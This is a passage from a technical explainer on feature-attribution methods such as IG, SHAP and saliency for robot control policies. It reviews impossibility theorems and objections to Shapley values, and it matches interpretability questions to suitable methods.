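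The same distinction appears in *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which tests policies that control robots using camera images and written instructions. It ranks blocks of input by their effect on whether the robot completes its task, then deletes or keeps the top-ranked blocks and reruns each task from the same starting point. This ranking predicted success better than one based on immediate changes in the action. It did not clearly beat the simpler method of removing one block at a time in the deletion test (0.81 against 0.78), but it did better at insertion (0.10 against 0.02). A ranking built from task outcomes has a natural advantage in a test of task outcomes. That is acceptable if the user wants to explain success, but the result doesn't show that action-based scores are wrong about actions.

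### A limit on what IG and SHAP can reveal

The theoretical objections apply even if every score is exact. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who must use the attribution alone to tell how a model's output changes when one feature moves slightly from its current value, for example whether the output rises or falls.

They prove that, for any two such behaviours, no decision rule based on a complete and linear method can guarantee better results than guessing. The rule's worst-case rates of correctly recognising the two behaviours add up to at most 1, the total a coin toss achieves. "Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. IG and SHAP are complete and linear, and so is GradientSHAP with enough draws.

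The theorem has two conditions:

- The feature is continuous, its possible values extend beyond the short interval in question on both sides, and the baseline has some chance of falling outside that interval.
- The set of models under consideration is rich enough. It must include functions that behave in either way near the present value and are piecewise linear, with two pieces, elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

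Two policies that each take a single reading, x, show how the proof works. Policy A's torque is 0.5x. Policy B's torque is x up to x = 0.75 and 1.5 − x after that. Both give 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 0.5 at the state x = 1, so every complete method gives x a score of 0.5 in both. But at x = 1, a small increase in x raises A's torque and lowers B's. The proof generalises this by fixing the model's behaviour near the state and changing it further away to produce any desired score.

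The gradient distinguishes these two policies. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, it can always show whether the output is sensitive to a feature. For larger changes, it can fail too.

The theorem covers the worst case, which may not be typical of the networks people actually train, so the researchers also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. For changes of up to 10% of a feature's range, they tested whether each method's scores could be used to predict if raising the feature would increase the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and IG performed close to chance in almost every case. The SHAP scores came from KernelSHAP for the five tabular datasets and from a version that blocks out groups of pixels for the three image datasets. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did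 much better than chance on images. None of these networks was a policy, although the tabular ones resemble policies that take a few sensor readings as input.

A better reply is that IG and SHAP explain how an output differs from its baseline value. A score of 0.5 for both A and B correctly accounts for that difference in their torque. Many people also use these scores to predict what a nudge will do. The theorem shows that this is not safe, but it does not show that IG and SHAP divide the difference badly.

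One way to test what a policy relies on is to run the network again on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues made 20 altered copies of each example per feature to establish the right answers in their experiments. Doing this for Ant's 27 readings would take 540 forward passes per state, compared with about 210,000 for KernelSHAP with 100 background states. Testing many features together needs far more computation. Checking ten pixels jointly can take around 20,000 passes, and this grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

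### Objections to Shapley values

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that both marginal and conditional fill-in cause problems. They cite Slack and colleagues, who exploited the unrealistic inputs that marginal fill-in creates to build discriminatory models that looked fair in KernelSHAP explanations.

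With conditional fill-in, the scores depend on which features the analyst lists. Suppose knowing reading A or B alone leaves the expected output unchanged, but knowing both raises it by 0.6, so each scores 0.3. If the analyst adds a third reading, C, that always duplicates B, the scores become 0.4 for A and 0.1 each for B and C, although the robot behaves as before.

Kumar and colleagues discuss two replies. Merrick and Taly favour marginal fill-in because a reading that the network ignores always gets zero, so if the network ignores C, A and B keep their 0.3 each. Frye and colleagues instead use known causes to restrict the order in which features are revealed, which gives a pure duplicate no credit if it is an effect of the original. Kumar and colleagues answer that the scores then depend on how much the analyst knows about causes. This is a real drawback, but for a robot some of this knowledge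 is reliable, such as how joint angles determine a foot's position.

Their second objection is about interactions between features. If the output is the product of independent features that each average zero, SHAP gives every feature an equal share, however different their values. With values of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature scores 0.5. But raising the second feature by 0.1 would double the output, while raising the first by 0.1 would add 1%. The equal split is reasonable as a division of credit, because replacing either feature with its average makes the output zero. IG with a zero baseline gives the same split, so this weakness isn't unique to SHAP.

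Two later papers test Shapley values against a logical definition of relevance, in which a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the model's decision. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can score zero and an irrelevant one can have a nonzero score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes-or-no inputs.

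SHAP can give a nonzero score to an input that is irrelevant to the decision. For example, suppose a car brakes if either of two sensors detects an obstacle, and only the first currently detects one. The first sensor's reading guarantees braking, so the second is irrelevant. If all four combinations of readings are equally common, SHAP gives the first sensor 0.375 and the second −0.125. The negative score makes sense as an average, because someone who knew only that the second sensor had detected nothing would expect less braking. But an engineer would be wrong to conclude from it that the second sensor was reducing the braking in this case. The two papers show that such conflicts exist, but not how often they occur in trained policies.

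No method can give a stable ranking of two sensor readings that are closely correlated and equally useful. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) simulated two such features and found that their order flipped about half the time, both with ordinary SHAP scores for tree models and with the SHAP library's interventional version. For a policy, it is safer to treat near-duplicate sensors as one group and hide them from the agent together.

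### Matching the method to the question

The table pairs each question with the method that has the best support so far.

| Question | Method | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Would a slightly different reading change the action? | Saliency, or rerunning the network with altered readings | Proof for very small changes; experiments on tabular data |
| Why does the action differ from the one in a particular earlier or normal state? | IG or SHAP, with that state as the baseline | Follows from the definitions; no test settles how to split credit for interactions |
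| Why does the action differ from the agent's average action? | KernelSHAP, or GradientSHAP with enough draws, using visited states | Follows from the definitions; depends on the fill-in |
| Which objects on the screen made the agent prefer this move? | SARFA or occlusion, with a filler that leaves a plausible screen | Insertion tests on four Atari agents; results vary by game |
| Does the agent need this reading to do well? | Blinding the agent or changing the environment | Direct measurement of return |
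| Could another agent learn the task without it? | Retraining without the reading | Direct measurement; Hopper only |

Of the four methods, only SHAP has been checked against lost return on several control policies, and it did well enough to help choose which readings to test first. If the robot can't fall over, an engineer could start by hiding from the agent the readings with the highest SHAP importance. If the robot can fall, even the lowest-ranked readings need testing, because in Hopper losing almost any of them could make the robot fall.
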